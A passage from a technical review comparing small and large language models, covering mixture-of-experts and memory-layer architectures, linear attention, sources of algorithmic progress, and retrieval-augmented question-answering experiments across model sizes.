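| MMLU (knowledge and reasoning) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 35.5 | 58.4 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
| DROP (reading a passage) | 41.6 | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |

Adding experts to the dense model raised its TriviaQA score by 15.8 points and its GSM8K score by 22.9. Computation per token stayed about the same, but the model had 6.5 times as many parameters in total. Cheng and colleagues didn't train a dense 27B model, so their results don't contradict the finding that dense models reason better at the same total size.

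The main saving is therefore in active parameters, but under some conditions a mixture-of-experts model can also match a dense model while having fewer total parameters. In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) trained more than 280 models with up to 5B total parameters. They compared dense and mixture-of-experts models with the same total size (1.1B) and the same training computation. The models with two and four experts needed 36% and 61% fewer operations per token, so they could train on more tokens, and they reached a lower loss, meaning that they predicted text better. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a mixture-of-experts model can outperform a dense one even with the same data budget, if it reuses the data and activates a suitable share of its parameters.

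This advantage may disappear for small models trained for a very long time. Ludziejewski and colleagues fitted a formula to their runs and used it to predict the best number of experts for a given amount of memory. For a graphics card with 24 GB, the best number falls from 16 experts at a training budget of 10<sup>21</sup> operations to one, a dense model, at 10<sup>23</sup>. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 15 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. With 640 GB of memory, the best design still has 16 experts at 10<sup>24</sup>. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the models they trained, and they concern loss, not answers to questions.

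Other work also suggests that larger models gain more from sparse designs. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* cites a study in which the advantage held beyond 50B parameters. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found in 446 controlled experiments that the best share of active parameters falls as total size grows. If so, mixture of experts reduces the computation needed to run large models but doesn't help small ones catch up.

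### Lookup memory

An ordinary layer uses the same parameters to store facts and to compute with them. Several designs instead give the model a separate store to read from. RETRO, an early example from 2022, retrieved text from a collection of trillions of tokens. Developers can edit an external store like this without retraining the model. Later designs put the store among the model's own parameters but read only a tiny part of it for each token.

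Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, replaced up to three of a model's ordinary layers with memory layers that share one store. The store holds a million or more pairs of learned vectors, each consisting of a key to search by and a value to return. For a query *q*, computed from the current token, the layer calculates

$$I = \text{top-}k(Kq), \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_I q), \qquad y = sV_I$$

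The layer finds the *k* keys that best match the query, turns their match scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of their values. Comparing every query with a million keys would be slow, so the layer builds each key from two halves, taken from two lists of 1,024. It can then search all the combinations by comparing the query with only 2,048 half-keys.

Berges and colleagues trained models on one trillion tokens with and without memory layers. Adding a million key-value pairs to a 1.3B dense model raised its TriviaQA score from 32.6 to 42.9 and its total parameter count to 3.4B. A mixture-of-experts model of similar total size scored 31.5, which is worse than the dense model. That baseline looks too weak, since experts added almost 16 points on the same benchmark in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues. One possible reason is that Berges and colleagues used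 one routing rule in training and another in testing. Their experiment is good evidence that memory layers beat dense models, but less convincing evidence that they beat mixture of experts.

With 64 million pairs, the 1.3B model scored 62.1, close to the 64.0 of Llama 2 7B, which had used ten times as much training computation. But 1.3B is the size of the base alone. The full model had 139B parameters, about 20 times as many as Llama 2 7B, so it was large in terms of memory.

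The gain also shrank as the base model grew. Sixteen million pairs added 26 points to the 1.3B model's TriviaQA score but only 4.5 points to the 8B model's, which rose from 63.6 to 68.2. The 8B models used a better mix of training data, which may account for some of the difference. Memory still raised the 8B model's MMLU score from 59.7 to 63.0, although its score on one of the two coding tests fell.

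### Engram

Engram, which Cheng and colleagues developed at DeepSeek and Peking University, uses a simpler kind of lookup. It takes the last two or three tokens and runs them through a fixed formula that gives positions in a large table of learned vectors. The same phrase always retrieves the same vectors, so they may not suit the context. The model therefore scales what it retrieves by a gate between 0 and 1:

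$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h)^{\top}\,\text{norm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *h* is the model's internal vector for the current token, which reflects the earlier text. The vector *k* is computed from the table entry, and both have length *d*. If the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions, the gate is close to 0 and the entry has little effect.

To test Engram, Cheng and colleagues removed 17 of the 72 experts that the router could choose from and used the freed parameters for a 5.7B-parameter table. Total size, active size and training data stayed the same. The model with the table improved on every benchmark in the comparison above. Surprisingly for a store of facts, it helped more with reasoning than with recall: BBH rose by 5.0 points, TriviaQA by 1.9 and PopQA by only 0.2. Their explanation is that an ordinary model uses its first several layers to assemble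 names such as "Diana, Princess of Wales" from their parts, and the table saves it from having to do this. The internal vectors at the fifth layer of the model with the table most resembled those at about the twelfth layer of the model without it, which supports this explanation.

Switching the table off in the finished model cut scores on factual tests to between 29% and 44% of their original level, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. Switching off part of a trained model also disrupts it in other ways, but the difference suggests that the table had come to store many of the model's facts. Scores on TriviaQA and PopQA had hardly improved, so the model seems to have moved facts into the table without learning many more.

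The best split gave the table about 20% to 25% of the inactive parameters in models with 5.7B and 9.9B total parameters. Expanding the table to 18.5B parameters in the larger models added only another 1.1 points on TriviaQA, though Cheng and colleagues think the model with the expanded table needed more training. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) likewise found only modest gains from adding more tables of the same kind. *Lngram* (2026) found that lookup memory improved a 2B mixture-of-experts model trained on 35B tokens. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) examines a similar table for Alibaba's models.

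Both kinds of memory let a model hold more parameters for roughly the same computation, but neither normally reduces the total. Engram has the practical advantage that its table needn't fit on the graphics processor. The positions it looks up depend only on the text, so the computer can fetch entries in advance from its main memory.

### Cheaper attention and hybrids

Attention is the part of a Transformer that lets each token draw on all the earlier ones. Each layer stores a key and a value for every token in the prompt, and the model compares each new token with all the stored keys. The stored data and the work per token both grow with the length of the prompt, so long documents need a lot of memory and computation.

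Linear attention and state-space layers replace this growing store with a memory of fixed size. In gated linear attention, one of the simplest versions, the memory is a grid of numbers *S* that changes with each token:

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\text{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t$$

The layer scales down the old contents by the factors α, adds the new key *k* and value *v*, and reads the result with the query *q*. Gated DeltaNet, a more elaborate version, first computes what the memory already returns for the new key, then writes only a correction. These designs save computation and memory on long prompts but need not change the total or active parameter count. In Allen-Zhu's models, each layer's fixed-size memory took up as much space as standard multi-head attention needs for 128 tokens.

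On ordinary benchmarks, the linear models did slightly better than the Transformer. At 8 billion parameters, an improved Gated DeltaNet averaged 68.0 across 13 tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 66.9 for the plain Transformer. Most of these tests depend on what a model learned in training.

When the answer was in the prompt, by contrast, the linear models fell far behind the Transformers as the prompt got longer. Allen-Zhu gave each model five statements of the form "[Name] was born in the year of [Year]", scattered through unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked for the first person's birth year. With no Wikipedia text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, the 8B Transformers scored at least 99.5% and the 8B linear models between 94.9% and 98.2%. With 2,000 tokens, the 8B Transformers stayed above 97%, but the best 8B linear model fell to 68.2%. With 4,000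 tokens, the best linear model scored 50.2% and the Transformer with Canon layers 94.6%.

A handful of retrieved passages can fill 2,000 tokens, so this weakness matters a great deal for a system that answers from documents. The gap was smaller on JRT, a set of tests that ask about a supplied passage, where the plain 8B Transformer scored 64.7 and the best linear model 62.1. Accuracy rose slowly with size. With 2,000 tokens of other text, Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers scored 47.9% at 1.3B, 54.9% at 3B and 68.2% at 8B. Five names and years would easily fit in the fixed memory, so Allen-Zhu thinks the models hadn't learned what to keep. He doesn't rule out that longer training or better data would solve the problem. All these models had only initial training, without the later tuning that released models receive.

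Popular "needle in a haystack" tests can miss the weakness. They place a conspicuous sentence, such as one about a "special magic number", in a long text. Linear models do very well on simple versions because the sentence stands out from its surroundings, but a clause in a contract or a dose in a clinical guideline usually doesn't stand out that way.

Many developers now build hybrids, which combine attention layers with recurrent ones. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5 uses three recurrent layers (Gated DeltaNet) for each attention layer, so only about a quarter of its layers need a store that grows with the prompt. The study had hybrid models read a text, then reset either the attention store or the recurrent layers' fixed-size memory before asking a question. It concluded that the fixed-size memory doesn't work as a store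 the model can look things up in, so the attention layers probably do most of the searching.

This should make hybrids much more reliable than purely linear models for answering from documents. But Allen-Zhu's 64 runs include no hybrids, so they don't show how many attention layers a hybrid needs to match a full Transformer. Anyone choosing a small hybrid for long documents should test whether it can find simple facts in documents of the length they expect to use.

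### How much progress came from architecture

Ho and others estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this reduction came from. They measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 3 if the new method needs only a third of the computation to match the old one.

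Researchers trained small models and reversed individual design changes, such as changes to how the model encodes word order or adjusts its parameters in training. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Combining the gains reported in separate papers can therefore greatly overstate progress.

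The switch to the Transformer, however, mattered more as models grew. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the gain from the switch was 352-fold, and a better balance between model size and training data gave a further 3.7-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the progress they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes. Their models had only 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure rests on a very long extrapolation.

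The switch to Transformers can't explain why one model matches another several times its size, because nearly all the models people now compare are Transformers or close relatives. The later design changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave much smaller efficiency gains, with little sign that these grew with scale. They took their estimate for mixture of experts, a roughly twofold gain, from other studies.

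*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past methods have favoured large models but offers another possible reason, which is that researchers were building ever larger models and looking for what worked best on them. If so, more research on small models might turn up designs that favour them.

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined seven model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public collections of training text from the same years. At a budget of 10<sup>19</sup> operations, moving from the oldest data to the newest gave a gain of 12.0, while moving from the oldest recipe to the newest gave 3.7. The two kinds of gain were largely independent. The recipes also included changes to training methods, so architecture accounts for only part of the 3.7.

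That budget is about 70,000 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B's, and the test was mostly fairly easy multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han warn that selecting data carefully may matter less for larger models, which can learn from almost any data, and that some design changes help only at large scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most progress in software.

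Experiments on models closer in size to those in real use support the importance of data. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares an old and a new data recipe on the same 10B mixture-of-experts design, with 300B tokens each. The new recipe did better in every group of benchmarks, especially mathematics and code. Allen-Zhu cites Nvidia results for 8B models trained on one trillion tokens. Averaged over ten benchmarks, models trained on one collection of text scored 3 points higher than those trained on a second and 7 points higher than those trained on a third. Canon layers added 0.8 points at the same model size, on a similar average over 13 benchmarks. So when a new 8B model matches an older, larger one, better data is a more likely explanation than a better architecture, unless the developer has trained both designs on the same text.

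## Experiments that vary model size and supplied documents

Small models have become much better at reading and reasoning, so supplying documents ought to help them keep up with larger ones. They do gain a great deal from documents, but a larger model with the same documents usually still does better. The results of two experiments seem to conflict. In one, a 4B model with more documents to search beat an 8B model with fewer. In the other, models of up to 7B usually failed to give the answer even when it appeared in the text they received. Small models probably fail less often than this second result suggests, because many of the passages in that experiment don't seem to have supported the answer.

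### A larger collection in place of a larger model

In *Less LLM, More Documents*, Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) paired five Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 14B, with document collections of twelve sizes. They split 264 million English web pages roughly at random into 12 shards of about 22 million each. For every question, the system searched the shards in use for the ten best documents, cut these into overlapping passages and gave the model the best eight, whatever the size of the collection.

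The questions came from three public sets: Natural Questions (1,769 real Google searches), TriviaQA (a sample of 1,000 encyclopedic questions) and WebQuestions (2,032 search suggestions). Ning and colleagues scored answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference answer, and *R* is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the answer, F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

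To compare documents with model size, they defined a catch-up scale, *n*\*. This is the smallest number of shards with which a small model *s* matches the score that a larger model *l* gets with one shard:

$$n^{\star}(s \to l) = \min_{m}\,\min\{\,n : P_m(n, s) \ge P_m(1, l)\,\}$$

Here *P*<sub>m</sub>(*n*, *s*) is the small model's score with *n* shards, and *m* is either F1 or exact match. The F1 scores on Natural Questions were as follows.

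| Shards | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 29.9 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 48.9 |
| 6 | 34.0 | 42.2 | 46.9 | 48.9 | 49.6 |
| 12 | 35.6 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 50.4 |

With one shard each, the 4B model scored 40.3 and the 8B model 42.4. A second shard raised the 4B model's score to 44.2, so its catch-up scale is 2. With three shards, the 4B model also passed the 14B model's one-shard score. Smaller models needed more documents to catch up with the next size. The 1.7B model needed three shards to catch up with the 4B model, and the 0.6B model needed six to catch up with the 1.7B model. On TriviaQA, the 1.7B model needed seven shards and the 0.6B model needed ten.

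The catch-up scale is a generous measure because a model only has to catch up on either F1 or exact match, not both. It also doesn't show how large the original gap was. On WebQuestions, the 8B model's catch-up scale against the 14B model is 1, meaning it needed no extra documents, because its exact-match score was already 0.05 points higher.

### The same models with equal collections

At the catch-up scale, the small model has more documents than the large one, but an organisation with the larger collection can use either model to search it. The bottom row of the table is therefore more useful for choosing between them. With all 12 shards, the 14B model led the 4B model by 2.5 points, down from 4.0 with one shard. On TriviaQA, the lead shrank from 6.7 points to 4.1.

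Some of these gaps are small compared with sampling error. With 1,769 questions, each exact-match score has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the 0.8-point difference in F1 between the 4B and 8B models is weak evidence by itself. But at 12 shards, the 14B model beat the 8B model, which beat the 4B model, on all three question sets and by both measures. A larger reader therefore seems to help, though the gains above 4B are small. Size matters a great deal below 4B. Even with all the shards, the 0.6B model scored lower than the 4B model did with one.

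### Why more documents helped

Ning and colleagues measured how often at least one of the eight passages contained the reference answer. This answer coverage rose as the collection grew. They then looked at the questions that each model got wrong without documents and calculated a utilisation ratio:

$$\text{utilisation}(n) = \frac{\Pr(\text{correct with } n \text{ shards} \mid \text{wrong with no documents})}{\Pr(\text{answer appears in the passages})}$$

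On Natural Questions, the ratio hardly changed as the collection grew. More documents therefore helped by supplying the answer more often, and the models became no better at using it. Adding the first shard corrected 16% to 21% of the answers that a model had got wrong on its own, and adding the second corrected only another 3% to 4%. After four or five shards, most further gains were within statistical noise.

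The 1.7B and 4B models had the highest ratios, near 42%, and the 14B model had a lower one. Ning and colleagues infer that mid-sized models in the range they tested can use documents more efficiently than larger ones. But the 14B model can answer more of the easy questions without documents, so the questions it gets wrong without them are probably harder to find passages for. The coverage figure appears to include all questions, which would understate the 14B model's ratio.

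They also estimated that searching one shard takes about 7.2 million arithmetic operations per question, whereas writing the answer takes about 1.7 trillion with the 0.6B model and 6.0 trillion with the 1.7B model. By these figures, searching adds almost nothing to the total computation. However, 7.2 million operations is the number needed to compare 3,500 pairs of vectors with 1,024 numbers each. The estimate therefore leaves out the embedding model that encodes the question, the larger one that reranks the passages, and the one-time work of building the index. Storage also grows with the collection. At one vector per document and 16 bits per number, 264 million vectors take up about 540 GB.

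It is less clear that a hospital or law firm would benefit as much from a larger collection. Popular facts appear on many web pages, so adding pages gives more chances to find them. The answer to a question about a firm's own contracts may appear in only one document, in which case the other documents only make it harder to find.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, using the documents of a fictional company. They kept the relevant documents in the collection while increasing its size from 1,144 documents to 511,959. The same 27B model answered at every size, and its score fell from 74.7 to 50.5 with keyword search and from 58.1 to 29.9 with embedding search. Adding documents helps when they contain answers the collection lacked, but otherwise it makes the right passage harder to find. Ning and colleagues likewise recommend that organisations with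 specialised collections improve their selection and search before adding documents of little value.

### Pandey's test with oracle passages

In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tried to measure reading separately from searching. The main test used SmolLM2 360M and three Qwen2.5 models (1.5B, 3B and 7B). Half of the 1,000 questions came from Natural Questions and half from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require facts from more than one passage. The collection held 500,000 passages of about 100 words each, roughly 2% of English Wikipedia. For 756 of the questions, Pandey found a passage containing the text of the reference answer, called the oracle passage, and placed it at the top of the supplied material.

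Pandey also classed each question as "known" to a model if the model's answer without documents was an exact match, and "unknown" otherwise. For the 7B model, 18.5% of the 1,000 questions were known. The table shows the percentage of exact matches on the 756 questions with an oracle passage.

| Questions and supplied text | 360M | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, embedding search results | 0.0 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
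| Unknown, oracle passage | 0.0 | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Known, embedding search results | 0.0 | 36.0 | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| Known, oracle passage | 0.0 | 43.0 | 54.4 | 58.4 |

With an oracle passage, the 7B model correctly answered only 14.6% of the questions it had not known. It also got 41.6% of the questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, and 51.2% with ordinary search results. Pandey calls this a distraction effect. The 360M model got all of its previously correct questions wrong, but there were only 11 of them.

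Whether documents help overall depends on how many questions fall into each group:

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = p_{\text{unknown}}\,\Delta_{\text{unknown}} + p_{\text{known}}\,\Delta_{\text{known}}$$

For the 7B model with search results, this gives 0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2, or a loss of about 3 points. With oracle passages, it gives a gain of 4.2 points. Pandey concludes that models of this size can't make good use of documents, and that adding search often harms their performance.

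The formula takes the shares from all 1,000 questions but the changes from the 756 with oracle passages. The percentages in the table imply that the 7B model could answer 166 of those 756, or 22%, without documents. With that share, search results lowered its score by 5.0 points and oracle passages raised it by 2.2 points. That gain amounts to 17 questions and could easily be due to chance.

The definition of "known" also exaggerates the distraction effect. A model probably got some of the known questions right by luck, and might miss them under any new prompt, with or without documents. Since it starts with a perfect score on these questions, its score can fall but not rise. The unknown questions have the opposite bias, so the net figure is more trustworthy than either of its parts.

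### Whether the oracle passages supported the answers

A more serious problem is that a passage can contain the text of an answer without supporting it. One of Pandey's questions is which country the Jutland Peninsula is in. A passage about Danish football would contain the word "Denmark" and meet the criterion, but wouldn't help answer the question.

This probably happened often. A collection holding 2% of Wikipedia's articles should contain the best article for about 2% of questions. Other articles repeat some of the same facts, but they are unlikely to raise that to the 76% of questions for which Pandey found an oracle passage. The search results also suggest this. Embedding search put a passage containing the answer text in its top 20 for 38% of the Natural Questions items and 31% of the HotpotQA items. So for more than half of the questions with an oracle passage, the search model ranked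 at least 20 passages above every passage that contained the answer text. Good search models miss some relevant passages, but rarely that many in such a small collection.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that text matching can be unreliable even when the contexts closely concern the questions. The paper calls a context sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. In 115 pairs of questions and contexts labelled by hand, 13% of the contexts that contained the reference answer were insufficient. Pandey's error rate is probably much higher, because Pandey's contexts only had to contain the right words.

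Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally. Excluding the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed the results by at most one point, but if most passages were unsuitable, most of the remaining ones would be too. A model told to answer from such a passage would be right to respond that it couldn't, and responses of this kind made up 24% of the 7B model's failures.

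Two other features of the design, exact-match scoring and quantisation, matter less. Exact match rejected answers such as a full sentence naming Canberra as Australia's capital. Accepting these would raise the 7B model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. Pandey also stored the four main models at 4 bits per parameter, which may have weakened them. In a check on 200 Natural Questions items, Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits scored 24.0% without documents and between 16.5% and 17.5% with search results, so quantisation can't be the only cause of the distraction effect. But the check doesn't show how well an unquantised model can answer from a good passage, because it used no oracle passages and even the best search method found the answer text in its top five passages for only 28% of Natural Questions items.

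Passage quality is also the most likely reason that Ning and colleagues' results differ from Pandey's. Their utilisation ratio measures nearly the same thing as Pandey's score on unknown questions, since both use exact match on questions that a model couldn't answer alone. Yet the ratio reached 42% for models of 1.7B and 4B, while Pandey's models of 1.5B to 7B scored 10% to 15%. Ning and colleagues' passages had to rank among the top eight from at least 22 million documents, so a passage that contained the answer was usually also about the question. Ning and colleagues also used models a generation newer than Pandey's.

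### Other tests of Qwen2.5

The age of Pandey's models can't explain much of the failure, because two other studies got far better results from the same model family. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Techniques for RAG in Small Language Models* (Mohammadi, Moeinian and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 3B on 390 HotpotQA questions, using the dataset's own documents, some of them irrelevant. With a standard prompt, the model averaged 76.8%. In Pandey's test, the same model got about 20% of all 756 questions right when given oracle passages.

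The two figures aren't directly comparable. Mohammadi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers and gave a quarter of the marks for coherence and usefulness, so a well-written wrong answer could earn some credit. They also didn't test the model without documents. But lenient marking would have to account for a gap of more than 50 points, and better documents are a more natural explanation for much of it. The best of 24 prompts raised the score to 83.0%, but it made the model write out much more reasoning and took about eight to ten times as long.

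*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) reports a test closer to Pandey's but reaches the opposite conclusion. The models were given oracle passages for questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. Qwen2.5 1.5B succeeded on 95.9% of questions, the 7B model on 92.3% and the 72B model on 91.8%. The 72B model was quantised, while the two smaller models ran at 16 bits.

Or's success criterion was very lenient, however. A model succeeded if it gave the tokens of the correct answer an average probability above 5%, even if it would actually have written something else. By this standard the 1.5B model succeeded on 53.6% of questions with no documents at all, although Pandey found that it could answer only 9%. Or also measured what fraction of a model's uncertainty about the answer the passage removed:

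$$\text{NCU} = \frac{S_{\text{without}} - S_{\text{with}}}{S_{\text{without}}}$$

*S* is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens, and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. A model scores 1 if the passage makes it certain of the right answer and 0 if the passage doesn't make that answer any more probable. The average was 0.864 for both the 1.5B and 7B models and 0.868 for the 72B model. Passages therefore make the right answer much more probable even for very small models, but these scores don't show whether small models write correct answers as often as large ones.

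In another test, Or replaced the answer in each passage with an invented name. The original answer still passed the 5% threshold in 35% of cases for the 1.5B model, 33% for the 7B model and 43% for the 72B model. Training may therefore influence larger models' answers more when a passage contradicts it. This is useful when the passage is wrong, but harmful when a hospital has changed its guidance since the model was trained.

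### Newer models and harder questions

Small models sometimes fail to use good passages. Joren and colleagues found that Gemma 2 and an older Mistral model often gave wrong answers or declined to answer even when the context was sufficient, while Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did well. But most small models in these studies are now at least two years old, and Llama 3.1 8B, which is just as old, did very well on the public health questions when given the guidance.

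*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) provides the best recent comparison. Its benchmark has 9,045 questions that people wrote from Wikipedia tables. Each answer is a list of three to ten items, such as the songs nominated for an award over a given period. The researchers tested nine models with and without the Wikipedia page that contained the table. They scored the lists with an F1 measure, using another model to judge each item. The scores of six of the nine models show the pattern.

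| Model | Without the page | With the page |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 4.8 | 47.7 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 15.8 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 |

The 3B model scored 34 points higher when given the page, so it clearly used the text. This is hard to reconcile with Pandey's view that documents help models of this size very little. Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized model, gained even more. It went from less than half of Claude Opus 4.6's score to within about four points of it, and overtook GPT-5.4 mini.

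The smallest models still scored much lower. With the page, the 8B Ministral model scored ten points higher than the 3B. The gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Ministral 3 3B was wider on questions that asked for several details about each item (82.8 against 28.7) than on simple lists (86.0 against 43.7). Formatting probably accounts for some of the difference, since the score depends on laying out the list correctly and the small Ministral models often failed to do so without the page.

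Model size made much less difference in the experiment by Ning and colleagues, where the 4B model came within 2.5 points of the 14B model on Natural Questions. This is partly because their largest model was only 14B, and partly because the tasks differed. A question from Natural Questions usually has a short answer that the model can copy from one of eight passages. For a ListQA question, the model has to search a whole page, apply conditions to a table and collect every item that meets them. A clinician's question about the standard dose of a drug is like one from Natural Questions, but asking which of a patient's medicines need adjusting, and why, is closer to ListQA, so a larger model should help more.

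For large models, search is more often the limiting factor. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested mostly large and closed models on only 50 questions that needed two to four facts from different news articles. Their search system found at least one relevant passage far more reliably than it found all of them, and the missing passages limited the scores more than the models' reading did. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for models of 12B to 14B. On two sets of questions requiring several facts, these models did worse with search results than with the full text, which the study mostly attributed to missing passages.

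### Training small models to use passages

Ordinary training doesn't necessarily teach a model what to do with eight passages when six of them are irrelevant. Developers can teach this directly by training the model on questions paired with both relevant and irrelevant passages.

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources*, trained models of 350M and 1B parameters to answer questions from supplied documents. They picked text excerpts at random, had another model write a question that each excerpt could answer, and then searched for further excerpts to go with it. This produced 3.1 million examples, some made harder by hiding information. The models learned to analyse the question, judge which sources were useful, and then either answer with quotations or refuse. They report that both models beat other models below 4B on HotpotQA and a similar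 benchmark, and were competitive with Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Pandey had suggested that documents are useless to models below about 1B, but the 350M model's results suggest that this limit comes largely from training.

Training a small model with a poorly chosen reward can improve some results and worsen others. Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026), in *Models for minimalist RAG*, trained Llama 3.2 1B by reinforcement learning on 2.2 million examples, many of them questions with supporting text. The reward depended only on how closely the model's wording matched the reference answer. In a test with retrieved documents, faithfulness to the sources rose from 0.639 to 0.681, but correctness fell from 0.636 to 0.541. The 10.8% improvement reported in the abstract is relative to the team's earlier model, which had a different base. The original Llama model had a higher average score than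 either of the team's models. *CTRL-RAG* (2026) proposes a reward that instead measures how much the documents contribute to the model's answer.

Irrelevant documents can distract large models too, but training can reduce the effect. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 80B total and 3B active parameters, whose score on factual questions fell by 30% to 40% when documents that didn't contain the answer were added. After training on questions with irrelevant text, the drop was only 10%. This supports Pandey's finding that the wrong documents can make a model miss questions it could otherwise answer, but suggests that developers can fix much of the problem with little effort. Prompting seems to help less. When Pandey told the 3B model to use the passages only if they helped, it scored 12.5%, compared with 12.0% under the original instruction and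 19.5% without documents.

*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), the most relevant test for a specialised field, uses legal questions from Bangladesh in English and Bangla. Before fine-tuning, supplying sections of the law lowered a 0.8B model's strict score by 1.0 point on average. After the model was fine-tuned on questions with legal text in the prompt, the same sections raised its score by 8.1 points. Its average score rose from 1.8 to 15.9, which is still far too low for legal work.

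*Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* (2026) found a similar limit in answering questions about research papers. Fine-tuning made small models better at handling partly irrelevant text, and good search brought them close to larger systems on questions they could answer by citing a source. Larger models still did better when a question required complex reasoning or came from an unfamiliar field. Fine-tuning is therefore most likely to help where users mainly look things up and the organisation has enough examples of its own questions and documents to train on.

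## Benchmark comparisons in which every model receives documents

When models of different sizes receive documents from the same field, the gap between them depends mainly on how they need to use the text. If the answer is one fact stated in one passage, models with 8B to 14B parameters come within a point or two of a 70B model. The gap is much wider when a model has to apply several passages to a new case. It can also widen when the search returns unhelpful passages, probably because larger models can more often answer from memory.

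### Finding one stated fact

Feldman and colleagues tested 11 models on 7,929 multiple-choice questions, each based on a single passage of UK government public health guidance. They tried three search set-ups and gave the models one, three, five or ten passages. The table shows the best result for each of nine models.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.5 | 5 |
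| MedGemma 27B | 99.2 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.9 | 11 |
| Phi-4 14B | 98.9 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.9 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.9 | 21 |
| Phi-4 4B | 97.1 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95.6 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 66.4 | 336 |

The Gemma 3 models show the effect of size most clearly because they share a developer and a generation. Increasing the size from 1B to 4B removed most of the errors, and increasing it to 12B removed three-quarters of the rest, but going from 12B to 27B made no difference. Llama 3.3 70B did better still, but it also wrote the questions, so its lead is weak evidence that a larger model helps.

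GPT-4.5 scored 92.5% without documents. With the guidance, it could have beaten Llama 3.1 8B by at most 2.1 points, because the smaller model scored 97.9% with it. Some of the smaller model's remaining errors may be due to flawed questions, since experts who reviewed a sample of 760 questions found that some were ambiguous or invalid.

Scores so close to the maximum are weak evidence of how the models would do on harder work. They may also overstate how well the models read. Feldman and colleagues report that the models beat GPT-4.5's score when given a single passage (Gemma 3 1B was clearly an exception). Yet the search put the right passage first for at most 80% of questions. Even a model that answered all of those correctly would have needed to get more than 60% of the others right to score 92.5%. It could have done so by eliminating wrong options, remembering the guidance or using a related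 passage.

News questions show a similar pattern, and the models couldn't have memorised the newest facts. *OKBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to write 2,350 multiple-choice questions from articles published within the previous day. With the source article in the prompt, Gemma 3 1B answered 70% correctly, the 4B version 86% and the 27B version 90%. Llama 3.3 70B also scored 90%. Student reviewers judged about 92% of a sample of questions to be clear, so faulty questions may explain why the largest models scored no higher. In both tests, as in the experiment by Ning and colleagues, most of the improvement from increasing model size came below about 4B parameters.

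### A 3B model that outscored 70B models

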